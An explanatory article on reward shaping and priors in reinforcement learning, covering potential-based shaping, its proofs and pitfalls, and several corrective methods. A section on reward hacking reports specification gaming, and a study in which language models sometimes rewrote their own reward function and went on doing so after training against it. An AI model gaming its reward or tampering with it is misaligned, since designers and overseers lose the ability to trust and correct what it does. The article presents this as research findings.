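# Reward shaping and priors in reinforcement learning, and the shortcuts agents exploit

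## What are reward shaping and priors in reinforcement learning, and why are they used?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal (the reward). The agent adjusts its behavior according to the rewards it receives, without being shown the right move. Researchers have trained programs this way to beat professionals at board and video games, and to control robots, high-altitude balloons and the plasma in fusion reactors. Often the reward for finishing a task comes too late and too rarely for the agent to learn from it, so designers add rewards for steps along the way, which is called reward shaping. The added rewards reflect the designer's beliefs about how the task should be done, so people often call them a prior, though the word has at least two other meanings in the field.

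### The basic terms

Suppose a robot arm, the agent, must put a mug on a shelf. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 50 tasks for one robot arm. At each step, the agent receives 39 numbers: the gripper's position and how far open it is, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same readings from the previous step, and the position of the goal. Each action is four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the fingers. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or a probability for each possible action.

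The plainest reward for the mug task is 1 when the mug stands on the shelf, which ends the attempt (an *episode*), and 0 at every other moment. The *return* adds up the rewards from now on, counting later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the shorter route is worth slightly more. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 1, a detour does not reduce the reward's value, so an agent that can always reach the goal eventually has no reason to go there directly.

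The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in state s and follows that policy. A mug held just below the shelf has a high value under a competent policy and a mug rolling towards the edge of the table has a low one, although both states pay nothing at that moment. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Optimal values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

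V*(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · (average V* of the next state) ]

In words, a state's value is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Many learning algorithms apply this equation repeatedly, so the reward at the shelf first raises the estimated value of states one step away, then of those two steps away, and so on back to the table.

"Optimal" here always means optimal for the *stated reward*, which is the reward function the agent trains on, including every added term. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. The learning algorithm has access only to the stated reward.

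### Why rewarding only the finished task tends to fail

The mug reward is *sparse*. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) makes the usual distinction between *dense* rewards, which arrive after almost every action, and sparse ones, which arrive only after a long sequence of specific actions. Until the arm has shelved the mug once, every reward it has received is zero and all its value estimates are equal, so it can only try actions at random.

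Random exploration can be slow even in a corridor 20 steps long, with a wall behind the start and the reward at the far end. Suppose a walker moves forward or back with equal chance, except at the wall, where it can only go forward. If h(k) is the average number of moves remaining from position k, then h(20) = 0, h(0) = 1 + h(1), and h(k) = 1 + ½h(k−1) + ½h(k+1) in between. The solution is h(k) = 400 − k², so the walker needs 400 moves on average from the start, while a directed walker needs 20. Doubling the corridor's length doubles the directed walk and quadruples the average random one. A wrong move here loses only one step of progress. If every wrong move sent the walker back to the start, as dropping the mug might, the average would be 3 · 2¹⁹ − 2, or about 1.6 million moves.

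Rewards can be even rarer in real tasks. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard test case, the player scores only by finding certain objects or reaching the exit of a room. In NetHack, the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect that victory, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour in AI systems, notes that it is too rare for rewarding it alone to give a usable signal. Replacing the zero rewards with a constant doesn't show the agent which way to go either. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers both a reward at the goal and a variant with a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal, but that penalty is the same whichever way the agent moves.

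Suppose the arm gets the mug onto the shelf after 200 actions and now has to work out which of them mattered. The angle of the grip at step 30 may have decided the outcome, and the next fifty wrist movements may have been irrelevant. This is the *credit assignment* problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1961 paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and illustrates it with a small maze in which the first choice alone determines whether the agent will reach the reward. Every later choice also precedes the reward, so a learner that considers only the order of events will credit them all. Credit assignment is also harder when some successes are due to luck rather than good decisions, and when the task is long, because each action then affects a smaller part of the outcome.

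### Paying for progress

Shaping addresses both difficulties by bringing some reward closer to the actions that earn it. The designer replaces the task reward r with r + F, where F is the *shaping reward*, an extra reward meant to speed up learning. In the corridor, F might reward each step forward, so the walker gets useful feedback on its first move.

An *interaction reward* is a shaping reward for touching, gripping, moving or approaching an object. Meta-World relies on such rewards. Its original pick-and-place reward guides the robot arm through three stages, which are reaching towards the object, grasping it and moving it to the goal. The original rewards for the other tasks adapt this template, and the one for the reaching task omits the parts about the object.

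An *intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own experience rather than from success at the task. A common form is a bonus for trying an action in a state where the agent has rarely tried it. The bonus doesn't depend on the details of the task, so designers can use it when they cannot say what progress looks like. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes intrinsic rewards as a kind of reward shaping and warns that they may change which policy is optimal. It also reports that in experiments they generally help agents explore and find better policies.

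The choice of rewards can greatly affect how often an agent succeeds, even when the tasks stay the same. Meta-World has had two sets of dense rewards. In the older set, the reward for picking and placing rises to about 1,200 at success. In the newer set, it ranges from 0 to 10, and the totals are more similar across tasks. McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithms on both sets and measured how often the arm completed its task. On ten tasks, PaCo's success rate was 26.2% with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones. MOORE rose from 61.4% to 83.2%, and Soft Modularization from 71.4% to 84.9%. McLean and colleagues think this is probably because rewards on a similar scale make values easier to estimate. However, MAML, a method for adapting quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with either set.

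So shaping can make a hopeless problem tractable, but, as Dharna and colleagues put it, it replaces the true objective with a proxy. A robot arm given extra reward for grasping trains on a reward for both grasping and shelving, and the designer assumes that the two go together.

### Three things that go by the name "prior"

Every learner has an *inductive bias*, which is anything other than the data that makes it reach some solutions more readily than others. It could not generalise without one, because infinitely many rules fit any finite experience. In reinforcement learning, "prior" can refer to inductive bias from three different sources.

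A prior can be a preference that the designer builds into the reward. Murphy uses the word in this sense when he describes shaping as a way to add prior knowledge about what good states look like. A designer who adds a bonus for touching the mug is assuming that successful attempts involve touching it.

A *prior over reward functions* is a prior in the statistical sense, a probability distribution that describes how plausible different reward functions are before anyone has observed any behaviour or reward. Suppose the arm's software gives probability 0.8 to "any shelf will do" and 0.2 to "only the top shelf counts". A person then puts away three mugs, all on the upper of two shelves. Someone who cares about the top shelf would do this every time, whereas someone indifferent between the shelves would do it one time in eight. Bayes' rule therefore raises the probability of "only the top shelf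 counts" to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ⅛), which is two thirds.

The last is a *behavioural prior*, the tendencies a learner has before reward training begins. For example, an arm that has first imitated human demonstrations starts out reaching for the handle instead of twitching as it would with a randomly initialised policy. Foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, are the extreme case. Developers first train them on vast amounts of human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and coding.

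What separates the three is how they respond to experience. A probability distribution over rewards gives way to evidence, and enough demonstrations will overturn a bad initial guess unless it gave the truth no chance at all. A behavioural prior can fade as reward training proceeds, though it has a lasting influence through the actions the agent tries early on, because an agent cannot learn from a reward it never meets. A preference in the reward does not give way. It is part of what the agent maximises, so more experience only makes the agent better at collecting it. A designer who wrongly believes that touching the mug is a sign of progress will get no correction from more training. (Some shaping rewards are exempt, because they pay only for changes in a *potential function*, a number for each state, and provably leave the optimal policy alone.)

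### Reward hacking and its neighbours

Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.05 for every step in which the gripper touches the mug, on top of the reward of 1 for putting it on the shelf. γ is still 0.99, and there is no time limit. The arm gets a return of about 1.25 if it grips the mug after 10 steps and shelves it 10 steps later, but about 4.5 if it never lets go. A good learning algorithm will therefore learn to keep holding the mug instead of shelving it.

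This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way that fails the intended objective. The particular behaviour, here clutching the mug for ever, is the *shortcut*. Reward hacking is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe as meeting the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. For someone who is only comparing algorithms, the clutching arm is a good result, because it found the policy with the highest reward. Dharna and colleagues distinguish hacks that exploit a flawed reward from hacks that exploit a loose environment, such as a glitch in a simulator. Fixing the first kind requires a new reward, while fixing the second requires repairing the environment, although they concede that the distinction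 is not always clear.

*Reward tampering* means changing the reward mechanism itself. The clutching arm does not change its reward function, whereas a tampering agent would overwrite the file that holds the function or the memory that holds the score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) counts tampering as one of six categories of reward hacking, while *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls tampering and specification gaming related but distinct. The distinction matters in practice because a better reward function does not protect against an agent that can rewrite it. There is also less evidence of tampering than of specification gaming. The 2026 review describes an experiment in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks and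 found that the models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function. This happened in under 1% of cases, after training that the review considers artificial, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal. If the shelf was on the left throughout training, the arm may have learned to carry mugs to the left. If the shelf is then moved to the right, the arm will put the mug down where there is no shelf. This earns zero stated reward, so it is not reward hacking, in which the score is high. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes much the same distinction. In practice the two can overlap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, links goal misgeneralisation to hacks that persist from one task to the next, such as a language model's habit of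 padding its answers because length once earned reward.

An arm that waves about and never finds the mug scores badly on both the stated reward and the intended objective. It has failed to learn, which is the problem shaping is meant to fix, and shaping can fix it without producing an arm that never lets go of the mug. Once the mug is at the shelf, the arm can finish and receive a reward of 1, or hold on and collect a bonus of c at every step. The discounted total of those bonuses is c / (1 − γ), or 100c when γ = 0.99, so holding on earns more reward only if c exceeds 0.01. A bonus of 0.005 therefore guides the arm to the mug early in training, and the best policy still ends with the mug on the shelf. With a bonus of 0.05, the best policy is to keep holding the mug.

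## When does a shaping reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent they had trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. It approached the goal on part of every lap, so it could collect the shaping reward for as long as it kept circling. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the reward had seemed reasonable at first.

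A small example shows why circling earned more than going to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10, the goal is 3 steps away, γ is 0.99, and each step nearer earns 1. Going straight there earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² · (1 + 10), or about 12.77. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50.25. The goal would have to be worth about 49 before going straight there earned more.

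An obvious repair is to charge 1 for each step away. Another is to let the potential function Φ(s) be minus the distance to the goal, and to pay γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s'. A step from distance 3 to distance 2 then pays −1.98 + 3 = 1.02, and the step back pays −2.97 + 2 = −0.97. The totals, including the reward for the goal, are:

| Course | 1 per step nearer | Same, minus 1 per step away | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
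|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 12.77 | 12.77 | 12.80 |
| Back and forth for ever | 50.25 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Standing still for ever | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

Both repairs make the goal the best course here. But in the last column, the shaping reward adds exactly 3 to every course, so it cannot change which is best.

### The theorem and its proof

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the task reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential function Φ. Their proof applies to *Markov decision processes*, which are tasks where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If the designer knows nothing about the environment or the task reward, no other form of F is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the whole reward.

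The first half has a short proof. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, this "telescoping" sum has shrunk to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero as T grows, because γ is less than 1. The shaping rewards therefore total −Φ(s₀) on every path. The bicycle starts at a potential of −3, so shaping adds 3 to every path's return.

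The same result explains what happens to the values of individual actions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q' be the same quantity in the shaped task. Every path that starts in s loses Φ(s), so the average over paths loses Φ(s) too, under any policy. Hence

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term does not depend on the action a, so the action with the highest Q also has the highest Q'. At distance 3 from the goal, without shaping, moving forward is worth 9.80 and moving back is worth 9.61. Shaping raises both values by 3, to 12.80 and 12.61, so the gap is still 0.19.

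A loop can still earn shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a preprint review, corrects the common misstatement that it earns none. One step forward and one back earn 1.02 − 0.97 = 0.05, and the agent can repeat them forever. But looping cannot raise the agent's return, because the discounted shaping rewards total 3 whatever the agent does.

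The factor γ in the formula also matters. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, charging 1 for each step away is the same as paying Φ(s') − Φ(s), which equals the potential-based reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'). With γ = 0.99, the extra term is a charge of 0.01 times the distance at every step. If two routes to the goal are equally long but one goes farther out, they earn the same return in the original task, but the route that stays closer to the goal earns more in the shaped task.

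The converse half of the theorem is that only potential differences are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged whatever the environment. Other shaping rewards can still be harmless in a particular environment. A reward of 1 for each step nearer the goal is harmless on a one-way track, where the bicycle cannot turn back, and the bonus of 0.005 for touching the mug was harmless too. But the designer has to know something about the environment to see that such rewards are safe. If a shaping reward is not a potential difference, someone can construct an environment and a task reward for which it changes the best policy, for instance by letting the bicycle turn round.

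### Conditions that are easy to miss

In a task that ends after finitely many steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can be nonzero, and the agent's actions influence where and when the task ends. Suppose the three positions on the way to the goal have potentials of 0, 6 and 12, and the goal has a potential of 0. There is a ledge beside the last position, and falling off it ends the attempt with no task reward. But the designer has given the fallen state a potential of 12, the same as the position above it. Reaching the goal is worth 0.99² · 10 = 9.80, while falling is worth 0.99³ · 12 = 11.64, so the best policy is to walk to the last position before the goal and fall off the ledge.

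Marek Grześ's 2017 fix is to set the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) report in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that this also works with several possible endings and episodes of varying length. Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential is learned from data, the designer must explicitly set it to zero at the end, because training does not ensure this.

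Designers may also want to revise the potential during training, for example as the agent's value estimates improve. This is a form of what Bahrpeyma calls dynamic shaping, in which new information changes the shaping rule after learning has begun. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the reward for step k is

γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

The two terms for a state cancel only if its potential is the same when the agent arrives as when it leaves on the next step. If a programmer uses the same version Φₖ for both terms of one step's reward and then updates it before the next step, they no longer cancel. What remains is a discounted sum of the revisions at the states the agent has visited, so the agent earns extra by going where the potential has just dropped. When the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or memory, the theorem applies to a larger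 problem whose states include those quantities, and Bahrpeyma warns against reading it as a guarantee for the original task.

A potential can also depend on the action, so that a designer can express advice such as "go forward here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced this version in 2003, with F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). The sum telescopes as before, but now Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the subtracted term differs between actions. Suppose the designer recommends going forward at distance 3 by giving that action a potential of 1 and going back a potential of 0. The value of going forward falls from 9.80 to 8.80 while the value of going back stays at 9.61, so an agent that picks the action with the higher value goes back. To follow the optimal policy, it must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions.

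### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People find it more natural to reward an agent for particular moves than to define a potential, but an ordinary reward of this kind isn't guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, which converts such a reward into a potential. The agent learns a second value function, Φ, from the adviser's reward with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled, Φ(s, a) = −(advice) + γΦ(s', a') on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average. They also claimed that if Φ starts at zero, the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions.

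Behboudian and colleagues found the error in that claim. The telescoping sum starts at the agent's present step, so the term to add back is the current potential, Φₜ, not the initial one. An initial potential of zero makes the correction unnecessary only for the first action. The construction itself suggests an error, because an agent that receives the task reward plus a faithful copy of the advice is in the same position as the bicycle agent.

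A test in a grid of four squares confirmed the flaw. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a bad adviser gave it 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the published method did not converge to the shortest path, even with more exploration at the start. The corrected method, which adds Φₜ back, did. But with a good adviser, who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The reversed sign gives recommended actions increasingly negative potentials. Adding the latest potential back then subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards added, which steers the agent away from those actions.

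Their remedy, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ falls linearly from 1 to zero over C episodes, after which the advice has no direct influence. PIES found the shortest path despite the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than the unadvised agent in the small grid, and its advantage was clearer in a 20 × 20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart.

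In the small grid, they tried several values of C, which sets the fading rate, and kept the best for each adviser (C = 5 for the bad one and C = 50 for the good one). A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way, and may fade bad advice too slowly, prolonging its harm, or fade good advice too quickly to benefit fully from it.

### Extending the guarantee to novelty bonuses

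Intrinsic rewards raise a different difficulty. A bonus for unfamiliar states depends on everything the agent has seen before, so it is not a function of one transition, and no one can write its potential down in advance. Forbes and colleagues observed in their 2024 paper that this isn't necessary. If Uₜ is the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t onwards, the bonus at step t is

Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

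which is already a potential difference with Φ = −U. Only the end of the episode violates the conditions. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonuses as usual and takes back the whole accumulated amount, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. The proof requires that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent takes later. Most novelty bonuses meet this requirement, but rewards for *empowerment*, which is roughly the agent's ability to influence its future, generally don't.

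A large deduction at the end of an episode could teach the agent that late states are bad, so one version of PBIM first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. A more general method, generalized reward matching (GRM), can subtract each bonus sooner, for example a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it.

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus for visiting a square for the n-th time in an episode was α/n. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, staying put for one step costs at most 0.005 in delay, while a second visit to a square pays 0.0125, so the agent gains by dawdling. The results for that setting were:

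| Reward | Average steps to the goal after training | Training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | did not converge | – |
| Plain novelty bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM, average not subtracted | did not converge | – |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

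The plain bonus made the task learnable, but the agent still took far longer than necessary. Subtracting the bonus soon after giving it removed most of the delay. PBIM has the same theoretical guarantee as the GRM variants, yet the agent still took about 51 steps. Without the averaging, PBIM failed here and in one of the two other settings. A policy can therefore be optimal for the shaped reward without the learning algorithm finding it.

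The problem is far worse in long episodes. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PBIM on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their baseline was random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens, identified by how poorly a trained network predicts the output of a fixed random one. They ran each version once, and with PBIM added the agent never scored a point. To cancel a bonus from the first step of a 4,500-step episode at γ = 0.99, the last step has to subtract that bonus multiplied by more than 10¹⁹. The agent responded almost at once by standing still with a probability close to 1. In DoorKey, where an episode lasts at most 640 steps, the factor is about 620.

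GRM with a delay of one step, the best of the delays tested, did learn to score, but significantly less than RND alone. PIES started well but declined sharply as the weight of the bonus approached zero halfway through training, because the agent needed the bonus throughout to learn this game. Its final shortfall against RND was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

Forbes and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that the total bonus be the same for every action. Their method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), interferes only when the bonus would reverse a judgement based on the task reward. The agent keeps separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus, and ADOPS compares each action with the agent's current policy:

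- If the action is worse on the task reward, but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the action is just worse.
- If the action is at least as good on the task reward, but its total with the bonus would look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus until the two are equal.

For example, suppose the policy's value is 9.80, turning back is worth 9.61, and turning back earns a novelty bonus of 0.50, with no other bonuses. ADOPS would reduce the bonus to just under 0.19. It would leave a bonus of 0.10 unchanged, because turning back would still be the worse choice. Unlike PBIM, ADOPS doesn't need episodes that end or bonuses that don't depend on future actions. Its proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training settles only on "stable" policies, roughly those where changing one action in one state would never be clearly preferable.

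Across 20 runs each, every version of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES and also beat GRM and PBIM. Forbes and colleagues report a significant advantage over plain RND only for ADOPES (p = 0.038), which starts with the ordinary bonus and phases in the correction as the value estimates improve. This is one modest result among several comparisons in a single game, but it is evidence that such a correction need not reduce performance where exploration is hard.

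### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, not how quickly an agent finds one. It holds whether Φ is plus or minus the distance to the goal. With plus the distance, the bicycle would lose 1.02 for its first step towards the goal and gain 0.96 for a step away. Heading for the goal would still be optimal, but the agent would probably take longer to discover that. At the other extreme, Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function as the potential, although anyone who has that function has already solved the task. A correct step then earns a shaping reward of 0 and a step back from distance 3 earns −0.195, so the agent can identify the correct step by looking one move ahead.

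Some theory addresses how shaping affects learning speed, though Bahrpeyma describes it as partial. Laud and DeJong (2003) attributed the benefit of shaping to a shorter "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that particular shaping rewards reduce the experience needed by an algorithm that explores by seeking novelty.

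When training is limited, even a harmless-looking change to the potential can matter. Suppose we add 100 to the potential of every state except the goal, which must stay at zero. Each step before the last now gives 1 less reward than before, and the final step gives −89, including the reward of 10 for the goal. Reaching the goal is still optimal, because wandering for ever from the same position gives a return of −99. But an agent that has not yet learned this long-run return sees only a heavy penalty for finishing. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that shifting a potential by a constant measurably affects learning with neural networks, even where theory predicts no change in the best policy.

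Many such learners also store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, which causes a problem if the potential has changed since a transition was stored. If the programmer updates only the arrival potential, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both potentials makes the transition a valid example of ordinary shaping, but the learner's shaping problem then changes at every update. Keeping the original numbers preserves the cancellation along the original path, but each training sample then mixes rewards from many versions of the potential. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice works best. This choice also affects recent systems, including one that learns its potential from a vision-language model's preferences.

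Programmers often rescale rewards during training to keep them in a convenient range. Dividing every reward by the same positive number is harmless. But if the divisor changes from step to step, the potential added on entering a state no longer cancels with the potential subtracted on leaving it. Clipping rewards can also change the task. The usual setup for *Montezuma's Revenge* clips game rewards to between −1 and 1, which makes 1,000 points worth the same as 2,000. Forbes and colleagues divided the rewards by 1,000 instead, to preserve the game's optimal policies.

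Finally, the theorem applies to whatever task reward the designer has specified, even a flawed one. If the task reward itself gives 0.05 for every step of contact with the mug, clutching the mug is already optimal, and potential-based shaping keeps it optimal. Bahrpeyma contrasts this with training on a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts which outputs people would prefer. There the designer has no separate task reward whose optimal policies could be preserved, and the safety of the training depends on whether the model's predictions stay accurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

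## In what sense is a reward function a prior?

A preference built into the reward usually remains after training, but potential-based shaping is an exception because it affects only where the agent's learning starts. A designer can also carry knowledge from earlier tasks into new ones by selecting a reward that helped agents in many of those earlier tasks.

### A starting guess

*Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After each action, the agent compares its estimate with the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. It then moves its estimate by a fraction α of the difference, which is called the error. The table has to start with some numbers, often zeros.

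Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that paying the potential-based reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s) has the same effect as changing those first numbers. Imagine two learners that go through the same experiences. One starts from estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward r. The shaped learner's error is

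r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a)

The other learner's estimates are higher by Φ, so its error is

r + γ[max Q(s', ·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same terms in a different order, so both tables change by the same amount at every step and always differ by Φ.

For example, suppose the mug is either on the table or in the gripper. When the mug is on the table, the arm can grip it. When the arm is holding the mug, it can drop it back on the table or shelve it. Shelving earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and give the held mug a potential of 0.5 and everything else a potential of 0. The shaping reward is then 0.45 for gripping and −0.5 for dropping or shelving. The shaped learner starts with all its values at 0, while the other starts with 0.5 for dropping and shelving and 0 for gripping.

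| Action taken | Error, both learners | New estimate, with shaping | New estimate, with changed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Drop | −0.298 | −0.149 | 0.351 |
| Grip again | 0.225 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Shelve | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both learners now rate shelving about 0.40 above dropping, so they would choose the same way under any rule that depends only on the differences between estimates. Wiewiora points out that almost all the usual rules are of this kind, including those that sometimes pick an action at random.

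The effect of the starting guess fades with experience. Each time the arm shelves the mug, the second learner's estimate moves halfway to the true value of 1, so after ten successes less than a thousandth of the initial error remains. The shaped learner keeps receiving 0.45 for every grip, but its estimates settle at the true values minus Φ, and these estimates rank the actions correctly.

However, a guess fades only for actions that the agent tries. An agent that usually takes the action it rates highest may avoid an underrated one for a long time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the growth is only polynomial. This is why a badly chosen potential can slow learning so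 much.

Even if the potential Φ is the optimal value function, the agent may have to try each wrong action to find out that it is worse, because shaping is equivalent to starting every action in a state with the value of the best action there. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends starting the shaped learner's estimates slightly below zero, so that the first correct action it tries gets a higher estimate than the others. In the bicycle example, where a correct step earned 0 and a step back earned −0.195, a starting value of −0.01 would work.

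The proof also relies on a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. In a neural network, a single update changes the estimates for many states. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. Wiewiora advised designers to set the table's initial values instead of using shaping when the states are discrete, but thought that shaping might still have advantages when they are continuous.

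### A lasting preference

Now suppose the designer gives the same reward of 0.45 for gripping but leaves out the penalty of 0.5 when the mug leaves the gripper. Gripping and dropping the mug forever earns 0.45 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 2.37. Gripping it and then shelving it earns 0.45 + 0.9, or 1.35, so the best policy never shelves the mug.

After the same four actions as before, a learner that started from zeros would rate shelving at 0.50 and dropping at 0.10, so it would still shelve the mug. With more training, its estimates rise towards 1 for shelving and 2.13 for dropping. As these estimates become more accurate, the learner comes to prefer the shortcut of dropping the mug.

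As with the bonus for touching the mug, a smaller reward would have been safe. The limit here is about 0.21, and a designer who has set the reward higher has to reduce it, remove it or fade it out.

### A reward selected for a limited agent

So far the designer has chosen the reward by intuition. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to define the best choice. They took their inspiration from evolution, which has given animals drives such as curiosity that do not directly produce offspring. Their framework has five parts:

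- an agent, including its learning algorithm and all its limitations
- a set of reward functions the agent could use
- a probability distribution over environments
- a history h, which records everything that happens in the agent's lifetime as it learns in one environment
- a *fitness function* F(h), which is the designer's own measure of how well that lifetime went

The *optimal reward function* is the one with the highest fitness, averaged over environments and lifetimes:

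r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which reinforces exactly what F measures. Because it is among the candidates, the optimal reward can never do worse than it on average. An experiment is needed to find out whether another reward does better.

The first experiment in their 2010 paper with Jonathan Sorg, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent in a 6 × 6 grid with barriers. Two of the four corners each held a box, which made six possible environments. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and left it satiated for one step, and it was hungry the rest of the time.

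The agent used Q-learning with γ = 0.99. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of each box but not on the agent's location. They ran the experiment in two versions. In one, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first half. These are the best rewards they found:

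| Situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
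| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best reward gave the hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. When food appeared only in the second half, opening a box merely reduced the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01, but the agent still preferred it to the alternatives. It spent the first half opening boxes, so it had already learned where to go when food appeared. The agent with the fitness-based reward had to start learning then. In both versions, the best reward produced more meals than the best fitness-based one.

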